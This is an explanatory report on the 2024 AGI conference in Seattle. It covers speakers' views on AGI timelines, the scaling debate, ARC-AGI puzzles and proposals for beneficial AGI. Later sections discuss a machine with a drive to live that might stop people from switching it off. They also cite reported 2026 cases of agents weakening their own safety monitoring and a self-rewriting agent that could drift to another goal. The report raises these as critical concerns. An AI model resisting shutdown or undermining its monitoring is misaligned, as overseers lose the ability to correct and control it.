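# AGI-24 in Seattle (August 2024): what its speakers said about AGI timelines and beneficial AGI

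## The conference: organisers, programme and recordings

AGI-24, the seventeenth annual Conference on Artificial General Intelligence, took place at the University of Washington in Seattle and online from 13 to 16 August 2024. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can learn and perform about the full range of human cognitive tasks, including tasks outside its training. Nobody had built AGI by then, and the speakers disagreed about how soon anyone would and what would make it good for people. They also disagreed about whether larger versions of the large language models (LLMs) behind products such as ChatGPT would achieve it. An LLM is a neural network that learns from a great deal of text to predict what comes next; developers then usually train it further to follow instructions and reason.

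GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site that covered the conference, explained the idea by contrasting it with existing AI, which could already outdo people at particular jobs, such as playing Go or diagnosing some cancers, but still did worse than people across a wide range of tasks.

### The term and the series

In *Who coined the term "AGI"?* (2011), Ben Goertzel recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about broadly capable AI under the working title "Real AI", which he thought too controversial. He asked friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel learned some years later that Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, had already used the phrase in 1997. Goertzel never thought the name perfect, because no real system will be totally general and nobody has a completely clear idea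 of what "intelligence" means. In the finished book, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), Goertzel and Pennachin distinguish AGI work from ordinary AI research by its explicit aim of engineering general intelligence in the short term.

Researchers still define AGI differently, so they could agree on everything a model can do and still disagree about how far off AGI is. In *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, Michael Timothy Bennett (2025) requires a system to adapt at least as generally as a human scientist, and he counts how much data and energy it needs to do so. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), whose many co-authors include the AGI-24 speaker Gary Marcus, require the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divide cognition into ten domains, which they chose to weight equally, and score them with adapted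 human psychological tests. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, with both scoring zero on storing new long-term memories. Under the equal weighting, a system could score 90% without being able to form any lasting memories.

The conference grew out of a 2006 workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, and has met every year since 2008. The AGI Society, a nonprofit, organises it. The society's first board formed in September 2011, according to its *Governance* page. In *About*, the society explains that AI research originally aimed to build thinking machines, but mainstream research turned to solving particular problems, and the people still pursuing the original goal needed a separate name for it, "AGI".

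Goertzel chairs both the Society and the conference's steering committee. He also runs SingularityNET, which he founded to build decentralised AGI. Rongchai Wang (2024) reported in *AGI-24 Conference Set to Explore the Future of Artificial General Intelligence* that SingularityNET sponsored the conference's free livestream. The organisers' statements about how close AGI is therefore come from people who are trying to build it. However, the organisers gave an hour of the programme to Marcus, a persistent critic of the LLM industry.

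### Cognitive architectures and mainstream machine learning

Bennett, who presented two papers in Seattle, sorts AI methods by their use of two basic tools, approximation and search. Most machine learning is approximation. Engineers adjust the parameters of a model that maps inputs to outputs until its outputs come close to the training data. Approximation handles messy data well and suits current hardware, but it is unreliable, hard to interpret and needs many examples. Search builds a solution step by step within a set of rules, as a route planner does with a map. People can check its answers, but the computation it needs grows steeply as the possibilities multiply.

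Much of the AGI community works on combining the two inside a cognitive architecture, which is a design for a whole mind with parts for perception, memory and reasoning. Three such designs recur in its papers:

- Hyperon, the project Goertzel leads, joins neural networks to probabilistic logic and a shared store of knowledge. Systems that mix neural networks with explicit symbols, rules or programs go by the name of neuro-symbolic AI.
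- The Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS), which Pei Wang of Temple University designed, starts from the assumption that a mind never has enough knowledge or resources. It draws uncertain conclusions from limited evidence and revises them as more arrives.
- AERA, associated with the Icelandic researcher Kristinn Thórisson, writes and inspects its own programs while it learns what causes what.

Goertzel's survey of the field, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2014), also covers purely symbolic systems, "emergentist" systems in which intelligence is meant to arise from many simple units, and "universalist" systems that start from a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent.

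By 2024 little separated the AGI conferences from mainstream AI research. The AGI Society's *The 19th Annual World Conference on Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) lists Yoshua Bengio, Richard Sutton and Peter Norvig, all eminent in conventional AI, among past speakers. Bennett counts DeepMind's AlphaGo and OpenAI's o3 as hybrids of search and approximation. The Society now describes AGI as the recognised goal of the whole field, so the original reason for a separate conference no longer holds, since it was that hardly anyone else was aiming at general intelligence. The main remaining difference in Seattle was method, with a preference for logic, explicit structure and learning from few examples over ever larger neural networks.

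### The questions for 2024

On the conference website, the AGI Society's *The 17th Annual AGI Conference* (2024), the organisers wrote of a growing recognition that human-level machine intelligence was "within our near-term reach". They set six questions:

1. What kinds of AGI could people build in the near term, and with what strengths and weaknesses?
2. What are the biggest unsolved problems on the way to human-level AGI?
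3. How should researchers measure AI systems as they approach and then pass the human level?
4. What are the most feasible ways to guide emerging AGI, both cognitively and ethically?
5. What roles should industry, government, universities and the open-source community play?
6. How will AGI change society, jobs and daily life?

None of the six is about whether AGI will arrive at all. The second leaves some room for scepticism, but it is about the obstacles to AGI.

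David Wood, chair of London Futurists and an adviser to SingularityNET, wrote a blog post on 4 July, *Anticipating AGI 2024*, encouraging readers to attend the conference (Wood, 2024). In it he separated questions about whether AGI is credible from questions about whether it is desirable. The first are whether today's error-prone systems can lead to AI that outperforms people at every cognitive task, and whether that could happen soon. The second concern the consequences, which might be catastrophic, wonderful or some of each. Wood took the danger seriously. He compared the spread of LLMs to the earthquake that damaged Pompeii in 62 AD, and AI that can improve itself almost unaided to the eruption of Vesuvius seventeen years later.

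Wood then argued that nobody can fully separate the two kinds of question, because discussing what an AGI would do requires some confidence that such an AGI could exist. The argument seems right for technical safeguards, since a method for supervising a system that rewrites its own code is of little use if such systems never work. It is less convincing for the organisers' fifth question, because people can argue about who should control a powerful technology without agreeing on its architecture.

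### Panama City and "beneficial AGI"

Earlier that year, Goertzel's circle had held the Beneficial AGI Summit and Unconference in Panama City. It ran from 27 February to 1 March 2024, with two days of talks and panels followed by two of participant-led discussions. Beneficial AGI means AGI whose arrival and conduct are good for people broadly. Wood and Angelica (2024), in *From AGI to BGI*, trace the abbreviation BGI, for "beneficial general intelligence", to the planning of this event. They contrast the event with the annual AGI conferences, which had mainly focused on which combinations of hardware, software and data would produce AGI. The Panama meeting focused on which would produce AGI with good outcomes for humanity and other sentient beings, and its organisers counted human institutions and relationships as part of the design.

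That concern is broader than alignment, which means making an AI system's goals and conduct fit what people intend or value. The Beneficial AGI Summit's *Agenda* includes a talk by Anders Sandberg of Oxford on a "second order alignment" problem. He worried that even well-aligned AI might run laws, markets and other institutions so much better than people do that these institutions would no longer need human autonomy.

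At the Panama summit, Goertzel moderated a panel on architectures for beneficial AGI that included Joscha Bach, David Hanson, Alexey Potapov and Rachel St. Clair. The AGI-24 organisers later advertised all five as keynote speakers. The summit did not produce an agreed programme. Goertzel proposed speeding up progress while defending against its dangers and decentralising control of it. Wood and Angelica found that "defend" and "decentralise" were popular with the participants, but that they were very unsure what either word implied.

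### Four days in Seattle

Tuesday 13 August was for workshops. Goertzel, Potapov and Matt Iklé taught Hyperon and its programming language, MeTTa, all day. Sessions in other rooms covered interpretable language processing, NARS, episodic memory for robots and other agents, and using AutoGPT (a program that lets GPT models carry out tasks semi-autonomously) to automate machine-learning work. A separate society for biologically inspired cognitive architectures held a virtual meeting that afternoon.

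Keynotes and papers filled the other three days. The AGI Society's *Schedule* has these twelve keynotes:

| Date | Speaker | Keynote |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Josef Urban | Solving One Third of the OEIS from Scratch |
| 14 August | Ben Goertzel | Development of Hyperon-Based Minds |
| 14 August | John Laird | A Blueprint for AGI |
| 14 August | Joscha Bach | The Cyber Animist Perspective on AGI |
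| 14 August | Paul Rosenbloom | Intelligence and Implications |
| 15 August | François Chollet | General Intelligence: Define It, Measure It, Build It |
| 15 August | Geordie Rose | A New Type of Game |
| 15 August | David Spivak | "All My Relations" |
| 15 August | Alex Ororbia | Beyond Backpropagation of Errors |
| 16 August | Gary Marcus | Taming Silicon Valley |
| 16 August | David Hanson | Living AI |
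| 16 August | Christof Koch | Why Consciousness is Fundamentally Distinct from Intelligence |

Three of these have little bearing on timelines or risk. Urban presented a self-improving system that had solved more than 125,000 number sequences from an online encyclopedia, according to CIIRC CTU's *Josef Urban and Thibault Gauthier Present at AGI 2024 Conference in Seattle* (2024). Rose proposed a class of games in which a quantum computer determines the winner. Ororbia reviewed predictive coding, a brain-inspired alternative to the usual way of training neural networks.

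The programme included six paper sessions of three papers each, held between the keynotes. Three sessions were on mathematical tools, one on cognitive architectures, one on safety and ethics, and one on consciousness and trust. The organisers scheduled the last two for Friday, the final day, along with the keynotes by Marcus, Hanson and Koch, so most of the material on beneficial AGI was presented that day.

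The organisers had advertised more than twelve keynote speakers. Wood's list of 4 July has sixteen, including Ray Kurzweil, the futurist known for predicting when human-level AI will arrive. Kurzweil withdrew because of unexpected travel conflicts, according to the organisers. He had probably withdrawn by 24 July, when Wang reported fifteen keynote speakers. The other three on Wood's list without a keynote slot are St. Clair, Potapov and Patrick Hammer. St. Clair and Potapov both hosted workshops on the Tuesday, and a "Patrick" who spoke in the Hyperon workshop is presumably Hammer. The organisers may have counted workshop leaders as keynote speakers, or some of the three may have spoken late on the Friday, where the schedule has a gap.

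Neither GeekWire nor the AGI Society's conference pages give an attendance figure.

### Panels

The surviving copies of the schedule list only one panel, on the future of AGI with memory in robotics, which was part of the workshop on episodic memory. These copies break off at 3.35pm on 16 August, after a coffee break, although the organisers had planned for the afternoon session to run until 5.20pm. It is therefore unconfirmed whether the conference closed with a panel on timelines or beneficial AGI. The missing hour and three quarters could have held a panel, another keynote, or prizes and closing remarks. GeekWire's report of that day's talks mentions no panel.

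In *Advancing AI Governance*, Baruo (2024) announced a related panel outside the conference for 7 August, six days before AGI-24 began. It was to bring together speakers from the Panama and Seattle events to discuss collaborative governance for a beneficial future.

### Recordings

The organisers streamed the conference and posted the recordings on YouTube, one long video per day. Rafal Rzepka, who presented a paper remotely, wrote in *Presenting at AGI2024* (2024) that anyone could replay the talks for free and that his own was 6 hours and 28 minutes into the second day's video. This matches the schedule, which lists his session on the afternoon of 14 August.

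Machine Learning Street Talk, a podcast and video channel and a media partner of the conference, filmed some of the keynotes separately. Its producers labelled Bach's talk of 14 August the second of nine videos from Seattle, but their notes give no release date. They also interviewed Bach straight after the talk and offered the interview first to paying subscribers. Marcus spoke on the morning of 16 August, and the channel released his talk the next day as *Gary Marcus' keynote at AGI-24* (2024), which lasts 1 hour 12 minutes. Chollet spoke on 15 August, but his talk was not released until 12 October, retitled *It's Not About Scale, It's About Abstraction* (2024). That version lasts 46 minutes and opens with a clip from a separate interview, so the day-long stream is the better record of what his audience in Seattle heard.

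## How close the speakers thought AGI was, and why

Ben Goertzel expected human-level AGI by 2029, while Gary Marcus expected it would not exist by then. François Chollet was more concerned with what would count as progress, and argued that the field had been measuring the wrong thing. All three thought larger LLMs would not be enough and wanted to combine neural networks with something closer to logic or programming. They disagreed mostly about how much work that would take.

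### Goertzel's case for 2029

Goertzel's date comes from Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Kurzweil plotted the growth of computing power and found that an ordinary desktop or server machine would roughly match a human brain by 2029, Goertzel explained in a 2026 interview with Shapira, *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*. Kurzweil then assumed that software would catch up, since people with faster machines can try more ideas. Goertzel has experienced how slow machines limit experiments. He recalled in the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *Facing Superintelligence* that training a network of 35 neurons in the mid-1990s took him about three hours on a fast workstation.

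Goertzel disagrees with Kurzweil about how soon human-level AGI would lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at almost all cognitive tasks. Kurzweil put the singularity, when machines far outstrip humanity, at 2045. Goertzel expects a shorter gap because he thinks a human-level AGI would program AGI better than people do, and could make itself ten or a hundred times more efficient by rewriting its own software, before anyone built it a better chip. On the Future of Life Institute podcast in 2025, he put the gap at one to three years. In 2026 he told Shapira that a significantly superhuman system would follow in six to twelve months, and one far beyond that in another year or two.

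His predicted date for AGI itself has hardly changed. In early 2024, according to Koetsier's *AGI in 3 to 8 years*, he gave a range of three to eight years, which works out at about 2027 to 2032. He gave Shapira the same range two years later. Writing for IT Brief UK (2026), he called AGI during 2026 "possible, not probable".

Goertzel's argument is weakest in how it treats effort. Shapira reminded him of his talk from around 2007 about reaching AGI in ten years. Goertzel replied that the title had included "if we really, really try", and that nobody did. Shapira then asked how Kurzweil could have known how hard people would try, and Goertzel answered that the curves already included it. This makes the forecast difficult to test, because Goertzel blames the missed date on a lack of effort but says the trend already accounts for effort. A hardware trend also cannot predict when someone will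 have a new software idea. Goertzel answers that the ideas already exist and mainly need to be integrated, so his forecast depends a good deal on his own design.

Around the time of the conference, Goertzel stated the 2029 date most clearly in Machine Learning Street Talk's *Ben Goertzel on "Superintelligence"* (2024), an interview released on 1 October. He also said he expected superintelligence within a few years of AGI. The channel may well have recorded the interview in Seattle, since it interviewed Joscha Bach there and the notes to Goertzel's interview link to the conference website. But the notes do not give a location, and they cite a paper from September 2024, though the producers could have added that citation afterwards. The interview is therefore safer as evidence of his view that autumn than as part of the conference.

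### Hyperon and the place of LLMs in it

Goertzel's keynote on Hyperon had the subtitle "PRIMUS, Neoterics, Mind Children". Hyperon is a mostly new version of OpenCog, his older AGI framework, and *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023) covers its software, its cognitive models and its links to SingularityNET's decentralised network. The main parts are:

- The Atomspace, the shared store of knowledge, made of nodes and links. Each can carry a symbolic type, a number or a rule for updating itself.
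- MeTTa, the language for procedures that work on the Atomspace.
- A set of learning and reasoning methods that share the store. They include probabilistic logic, which draws uncertain conclusions from uncertain premises, and evolutionary learning, which varies candidate programs and keeps the better ones.
- PRIMUS, the cognitive model, which is a plan for how these methods should work together as one mind.

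The AGI Society's workshop programme lists Neoterics and Mind Children under applications and related projects. Mind Children is a robotics venture. By 2025 it had a wheeled humanoid robot, about three and a half feet tall, that talked and picked things up.

LLMs have a supporting role in Hyperon. Early logic-based AI failed partly because people had to enter common-sense facts as formulas by hand. An LLM can now translate millions of ordinary sentences into formulas for the logic system to reason over. Goertzel also argues that Hyperon's methods are more alike than they look, and he has tried to show that each is a form of approximate stochastic dynamic programming, which means choosing steps by estimating their uncertain future payoff. If he is right, engineers need to make only one kind of computation run fast.

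Goertzel disagrees with the big AI companies about what should be at the centre of an AI system. They use an LLM and attach memory, logic and tools to it. He expects that design to be capable of about 95% of human jobs but still fall short of AGI, because the model stops learning when its developers freeze it and mostly recombines what it has seen. A network trained only on music from before 1900, he says, would never come up with hip hop. He told Shapira that his own and other teams had prototyped the missing abilities, though separate prototypes are still far from a single system with all of them.

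John Laird of the University of Michigan, who spoke directly after Goertzel, also proposed combining different systems, in his case a cognitive architecture and generative models such as LLMs. Such a design is attractive because generative models have broad knowledge, which cognitive architectures usually have very little of, and the architecture can store the settled goals and lasting memories that the models lack on their own.

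### Marcus's case against scaling

Marcus argued against the scaling hypothesis, the claim that more data, computing power and model size will by themselves lead to AGI. According to Machine Learning Street Talk's summary, he reviewed the problems he had listed in his AGI-21 keynote three years earlier and found that many remained despite significant advances. He said LLMs were unreliable, made things up and did not truly understand concepts.

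Marcus argued from this that the returns from scaling were diminishing. If a fault comes from too little data, more data should reduce it, so a fault that persists through several much larger models probably has another cause. He thought the cause was the lack of explicit concepts, and he wanted neuro-symbolic systems with an understanding of space, time and causality built in from the start.

The argument is reasonable, but "still unreliable" could describe a model that fails half the time or one that fails once in a thousand tries, and the second is much closer to AGI. Models can also be improving while they remain unreliable.

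Marcus has held this position since. In February 2025, Marcus (2025) wrote in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* that investors had put about half a trillion dollars into scaling and that pure scaling had failed to produce AGI. He made a similar argument about diminishing returns to Hoffmann in *'Not on the Best Path'*. At the World Science Festival he went further and said the field was already moving away from scaling. He credited most recent progress to the "harness", the ordinary software around a model, such as loops, conditionals and Python interpreters, which he counts as symbolic AI.

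### The AI winter exchange

An AI winter is a collapse in funding for AI and interest in it after disappointed expectations. Marcus predicted that one might be coming because AI companies were overvalued and unprofitable and had promised too much. Excitement about generative AI was already fading, as Goldman (2024) reported a week before the conference in *Generative AI is getting kicked off its pedestal*. In June, Marcus had told readers of *The Great AI Retrenchment has begun* to expect "downsized expectations throughout 2024 and 2025".

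This prediction does not depend on his technical argument, because investors could abandon a technology that is still improving if it costs too much to run, or keep funding one that has stalled.

Goertzel's reply begins at about 1 hour 7 minutes, in the last five minutes of the recording. Readers discussed it under a post by Marcus about the talk. One agreed with Goertzel that investment in LLMs would crash, but thought too many people had seen what AI could do for the whole field to enter another AI winter, and expected the money to move to other approaches. It is unclear how much of this is Goertzel's view and how much is the reader's. Another reader objected to Goertzel's suggestion that companies could build valuable specialised products on LLMs, arguing that the models would always make errors.

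Fourteen months later the worry had returned. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Is there an AI Winter coming?* (2025) attributed it to disappointment with GPT-5 and to an MIT study claiming that 95% of organisations saw no measurable return on their AI spending. The Bank of England had also warned about a bubble. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Could an Alternative AI Save Us From a Bubble?* described OpenAI as worth half a trillion dollars while losing billions every month.

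No AI winter had come by December 2026. Xinhua (2026) reported in *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* that the chipmaker's quarterly revenue was $115.8 billion, about twice the figure of a year before, and that nearly all of it came from data centres. So the crash in LLM investment that the reader attributed to Goertzel had not happened either. But Nvidia's revenue is other companies' spending, and it doesn't show whether those companies will earn the money back, so Marcus may yet be right about profitability.

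### Chollet: skill is not intelligence

Chollet began with the excitement of early 2023, when people expected AI to replace lawyers and programmers within a year or so because it could pass their exams. US employment was higher by August 2024 than in early 2023. He thought the exams had misled people, since exam designers assume that candidates have not already seen the answers, but LLMs had been trained on most of the internet.

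Chollet hypothesized that an LLM's performance depends on how familiar a task is and not at all on how complex it is. For example, he said, when early ChatGPT was asked whether ten kilos of steel weigh more than one kilo of feathers, it answered that they weigh the same, because it had so often seen the question with equal weights. LLMs could decode a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter a fixed number of places down the alphabet, when the shift was common in online examples, such as three or five, but failed when it was thirteen. Developers corrected individual failures with the help of human annotators, whom Chollet estimated at 10,000 to 30,000 working full time, but the models failed again on slightly different questions.

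This rests on Chollet's distinction between skill and intelligence. He compared skill to a road network, which connects places chosen in advance, and intelligence to a road-building company, which can connect new places as needed. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system turns its built-in knowledge and experience into the ability to deal with new situations. If two systems reach the same skill, the one that needed less data is more intelligent. A high score therefore means little until we know how much preparation went into it.

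### One puzzle, and the scores

Chollet built ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests, to measure this. Every puzzle is different from the others, so memorising solutions should not help, and the puzzles call only on knowledge that people have from early childhood, such as objects, simple geometry, small numbers and the idea that some things act with a purpose. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns each input into its output, and applies the rule to a new input. Here is a simplified puzzle in the same style, with `#` for green, `o` for yellow and a dot for an empty cell:

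```
Example 1            Example 2            Test
input     output     input     output     input
......    ......     ......    ......     ..........
.####.    .####.     .####.    .####.     .#####.##.
.#..#.    .#oo#.     .#....    .#....     .#...#.#..
.####.    .####.     .####.    .####.     .#...#.##.
......    ......     ......    ......     .#####....
```

..........
```

The rule that fits both examples is to colour an empty cell yellow if every path from it to the edge of the grid crosses green. In the first example the green shape is closed, so the two cells inside it turn yellow. Each has green on three sides, but that alone isn't enough, because the cell just inside the open shape in the second example also has three green neighbours and stays empty. Most people see within seconds that, in the test, the six cells inside the large box turn yellow and the open shape on the right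 stays as it is.

Chollet told the Seattle audience that most leading LLMs solved between 5% and 9% of the puzzles, while Claude 3.5 solved 21% and the best system of any kind solved about 40%. Two people who tried the private set scored 97% and 98%, and together they solved every puzzle. He also estimated that crude program search would reach at least 50% with enough computing power, because the entries to a 2020 competition had together solved about that share. In June he and Mike Knoop had launched a competition with over a million dollars in prizes, including a large one for passing 85%.

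Program search means trying out small programs until one reproduces all the examples. The difficulty is the number of candidates. With 100 basic operations, there are 100⁵, or ten billion, five-step programs. Chollet proposed letting a neural network guess, using something like intuition, which operations look promising. If it could narrow the choice to five at each step, only 3,125 programs would remain, and the computer could check each one exactly by running it against the examples.

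Scores rose quickly after the conference. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering. ARC Prize (2024) found that it scored about twice as much as GPT-4o and roughly the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best competition entry reached 55.5% by the end of the year. *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, has a discussion that includes later scores of 32% for o1 and about 76% or 87% for its successor o3, depending on how much computing power o3 used. The higher score passed the 85% threshold but did not meet the terms of the prize, because entries had to be self-contained and finish within 12 hours on a modest machine.

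Chollet acknowledged o3 as a significant breakthrough. He had also prepared a harder test, ARC-AGI-2, on which the cheaper version of o3 scored 4% in partial testing. That result is from spring 2025 and is very weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Answering each success with a new test is awkward, though Chollet can fairly reply that people still find the new puzzles easy, and that the test is obsolete only when people do no better on it than the machine.

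His general view has not changed. Chollet (2025) writes in the abstract of *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* that "large-scale pretraining has plateaued on true generalization", and he asks for tests in which a system must explore an unfamiliar environment. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reports that he expects the field to move to systems that work out solutions to new problems much as a programmer would.

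### Scaled LLMs, or LLMs with something added?

Both sides of the scaling dispute cite the progress since 2024 as evidence for their view. Which side it supports depends on the version of the scaling hypothesis.

The sceptics have the stronger case if the hypothesis is that size and data alone are enough. The jump on ARC-AGI came with models that had extra training in reasoning and spent more computation on each answer. Goertzel told Shapira that coding and mathematics systems run an LLM in a loop with a code interpreter or a program that verifies proofs, which catches the model's mistakes. He pointed to some 600,000 lines of leaked code from Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, as a sign of how much engineering surrounds the model. In a March 2025 survey of 475 AI experts by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum post,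 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

But people who believe in scaling can answer that reasoning training is itself a way to spend more computing power, and ARC Prize notes that OpenAI presented o1 as a new paradigm for scaling. The LLM is also still at the centre of these systems, where Goertzel said it should not be. The added parts are far more modest than what Marcus asked for in Seattle. A Python interpreter is symbolic, but it has no built-in understanding of space, time or causality. Chollet's proposal fits these systems better, since he described something close to a network that suggests answers and an exact procedure that checks them.

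Mathematical results from 2026 count against all three. Chollet's hypothesis implies that LLM-based systems should have got nowhere with unsolved problems, since the internet has no solutions to memorise, and Goertzel's account implies that they lack the creativity to solve them. Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that OpenAI released an AI-generated proof in November that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which governs how fast the work grows with the size of the matrices, is exactly 9/4. Many researchers had expected it to be 2. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, the pseudonymous djbinder (2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. Joscha Bach's abstract for AGI-24 had left open whether systems that imitate human work could go far beyond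 it, and in mathematics they now have.

Mathematics may be a favourable case, because a computer can check a proof. Results are weaker where checking is slow or expensive. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI (2026) asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen, and the better one achieved 15% of the human method's gain. This result also bears on Goertzel's fast route to superintelligence, which requires an AGI that is good at this kind of work.

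### What counts as AGI, and current forecasts

Paul Rosenbloom of the University of Southern California set out three nested levels of intelligence in his keynote rather than settling on one definition. He called them immediate, cumulative and full-spectrum, and used them to discuss LLMs and the singularity, among other things. The names suggest that immediate intelligence is about acting well now, cumulative intelligence adds learning over time, and full-spectrum intelligence covers the whole range. If so, a model that reasons very well but forgets everything afterwards would have reached the first level some time ago and could be years from the third.

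A misunderstanding that summer shows how much the definition of AGI can matter. Marcus had reported that Kurzweil's date had slipped from 2029 to 2032. Kurzweil then explained that he had been talking about AI matching the best human poets, a higher bar than AGI. Marcus published the correction in *Clarification from Ray Kurzweil* but stood by his own prediction that AGI would not arrive by 2029. Goertzel's forecast also depends on the definition. He would think current methods sufficient if AGI meant a system able to do 95% of human jobs, a definition he attributes to OpenAI's Sam Altman.

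Forecasts in late 2026 are still far apart. DeepMind's Shane Legg gave a 65% chance of what he calls "Minimal AGI" before 2028 (Digg, 2026, *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*). The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters, who have strong records of prediction, when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming it happens this century (2026, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*). The median expert answered 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. This milestone is much more demanding than Legg's, and the panel answered in April and May, before most of the year's AI results in mathematics.

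Rob Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026* (2026), calls the gap between clean and messy work one of the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting. Clean tasks have clear instructions and checkable results. To test AI systems on messy work, researchers have had them run simulated vending machines, organise live events, and manage a real café and shop, including staff, suppliers and government paperwork. In his review, recorded on 3 July, Wiblin found that models still struggled with such complex work.

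## How the speakers proposed to make AGI good for people

David Hanson thought the greatest danger was that people would fail to build AGI in time, so he wanted to build it soon and raise it with care. Gary Marcus was more worried about the companies already selling AI, and wanted regulation. Ben Goertzel was more worried about a few governments or companies controlling the first AGI, so he wanted to spread control widely. Christof Koch and Joscha Bach disagreed about whether a computer could feel anything, which affects what people would owe an AGI.

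### Hanson's "baby AGI"

Hanson, the roboticist behind the talking robot Sophia, said in his keynote that an AGI would need "bio-drives", motives modelled on those of living things. He said that these, together with a mind, a body and a desire to live, would give the machine a self. He calls this the whole-organism architecture, or WHOA, because he imagines the machine waking up and saying "Whoa! Where am I?" He expected it would then look for what it had in common with humans and other living beings.

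The first such machines would be "baby AGI", GeekWire reported, and people would have to nurture them rather than treat them as tools. Hanson thought there would be time for this because he did not expect AGI to go "foom", or suddenly become superintelligent, right away. His reasons seem to have been mostly practical. He had gathered a "little hacker group" to try out biologically inspired designs, and people who build by trial and error expect many weak versions before a strong one. But weak early versions don't guarantee that a later one will improve slowly, and Goertzel's forecast of a superhuman system within a year would leave very little time for nurturing.

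Hanson wanted AGI soon because of environmental damage. He said people were depleting the ecosystem beyond what they could restore, and that even if they stopped today and lived quietly on solar power, it would probably be too late. He argued that humans were not smart enough to solve this alone, so humanity would die out without AGI. His argument depends on intelligence being what humans most lack, but the main obstacle may be a lack of money or political agreement. It also compares a world without AGI only to one where AGI works as intended.

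Goertzel makes a similar argument, telling Shapira that nuclear arms, future bioweapons and warlike leaders already put humanity in danger. Shapira pointed out that a risky AGI might be worth trying if civilisation had an 80% chance of destroying itself by 2100 anyway, but that caution would make more sense if the chance were 10%. Goertzel did not think anyone could estimate the figure, and when Shapira asked for his probability of doom, he jokingly answered "π percent". Without some estimate, it is hard to see how either man can know that hurrying is safer.

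A machine that wants to live might also "fix" itself so that nobody could turn it off. Hanson answered that future developers would have to be prudent, which is not much of a safeguard because it leaves open what a prudent developer would do. He and his colleagues have since written up the design in *Sentience Quest* (Hanson, Varcoe and colleagues, 2025). They want the machine to reprogram itself and survive "in the wild". They leave safety protocols to future work, though they want them ready before the technology crosses critical thresholds.

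### From wanting to live to caring about people

A young machine that depended on people for electricity and repairs would have a reason to stay on good terms with them, but only for as long as it depended on them. Wanting to live does not make animals kind in general, since predators want to live as much as their prey does. Mammals care for their young because parents who did so left more descendants, and nothing similar would happen to a machine unless its designers arranged it.

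A desire to live could also set the machine against people, because they can switch it off. OpenAI reported cases in 2026 of its agents weakening their own safety monitoring, though nobody had designed those agents to want to live. That desire would give a machine one more reason to weaken its monitoring.

The 2025 design no longer relies on this step. It has three separate principles, "Live", "Love" and "Learn". "Live" covers self-maintenance and managing resources. "Love" covers reading social cues, cooperating, modelling other agents and "potentially aligning with human values". The engineers therefore add care themselves, which raises the problem of what the machine should do when staying alive conflicts with caring. Fixed rules handle the machine's reflexes, LLMs do much of its slower thinking, and a scheduler ranks its competing goals, but Hanson and colleagues give no rule for which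 principle should take priority.

Hanson was interviewed at the conference for Machine Learning Street Talk's *David Hanson's Vision for Sentient Robots* (2024). He proposed basing AI morality on what he calls "existential pattern ethics" and aiming for "super wisdom", not just superintelligence. He also wanted people everywhere to have access to AI, and worried that enhancing humans with technology would worsen inequality.

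### Goertzel's argument from upbringing

Goertzel, too, compares alignment to raising children. He told Shapira that raising a child to be loving is "not that hard" and that his three adult children had turned out pretty nice. Shapira objected that some of a child's compassion is built in. Goertzel agreed that the capacity for compassion is built in, and said engineers would have to supply the equivalent by building a system with motives at its core and compassion among its top goals. The system would then mature by doing useful work with people.

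He has also tried to show mathematically that such a system would stay compassionate while it rewrote itself. His argument uses fixed points, which here are sets of values that a rewrite leaves unchanged. If compassionate values are a fixed point, and systems that start near it tend to move towards it, then a system that starts out compassionate should remain so.

Goertzel admits that he has not found a convincing argument that an AGI which starts out nasty would become compassionate. He also admits that his result holds only for systems with a great deal of computing power, which could simulate the effects of a change to their code before making it. He could not prove the same for a system barely at the human level, even though he thinks the most dangerous period is between the first human-level AGI and superintelligence.

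Goertzel's experiments so far are modest. OmegaClaw, an agent that joins an LLM to a symbolic memory, can rewrite its own code while a user talks to it. It sometimes breaks itself or badly misunderstands what the user wants. His team now has it try changes on a clone first. This should catch changes that stop the program working, but it could miss a change that leaves the program working well towards a different goal. The team had not yet added the compassionate goal system when he described the experiments.

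Shapira also raised the orthogonality thesis, the claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Goertzel thought it was probably true in principle but irrelevant, because people will not pick an AGI at random from all possible minds. That is a fair reply to arguments based only on random selection, but it doesn't show that developers can make the particular mind they want. Goertzel also fears that the first developers to succeed will be thinking about wealth and power.

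### Spivak's mathematics of care

David Spivak, a mathematician, thought researchers had no good way to keep track of care. In the 1930s, a "computer" was a person, often a woman, who did long calculations by hand. In *All my relations*, the slides for his keynote, Spivak (2024) argues that these people did accurate work because they cared about something, such as their family or the mission, and that Alan Turing copied only the mechanical part of the job. Engineers have since scaled that part up by about 20 orders of magnitude, but the processors and LLMs still do not care. Spivak compared intelligence to electric current and care to voltage, which multiply to give power, so nothing happens if either is zero.

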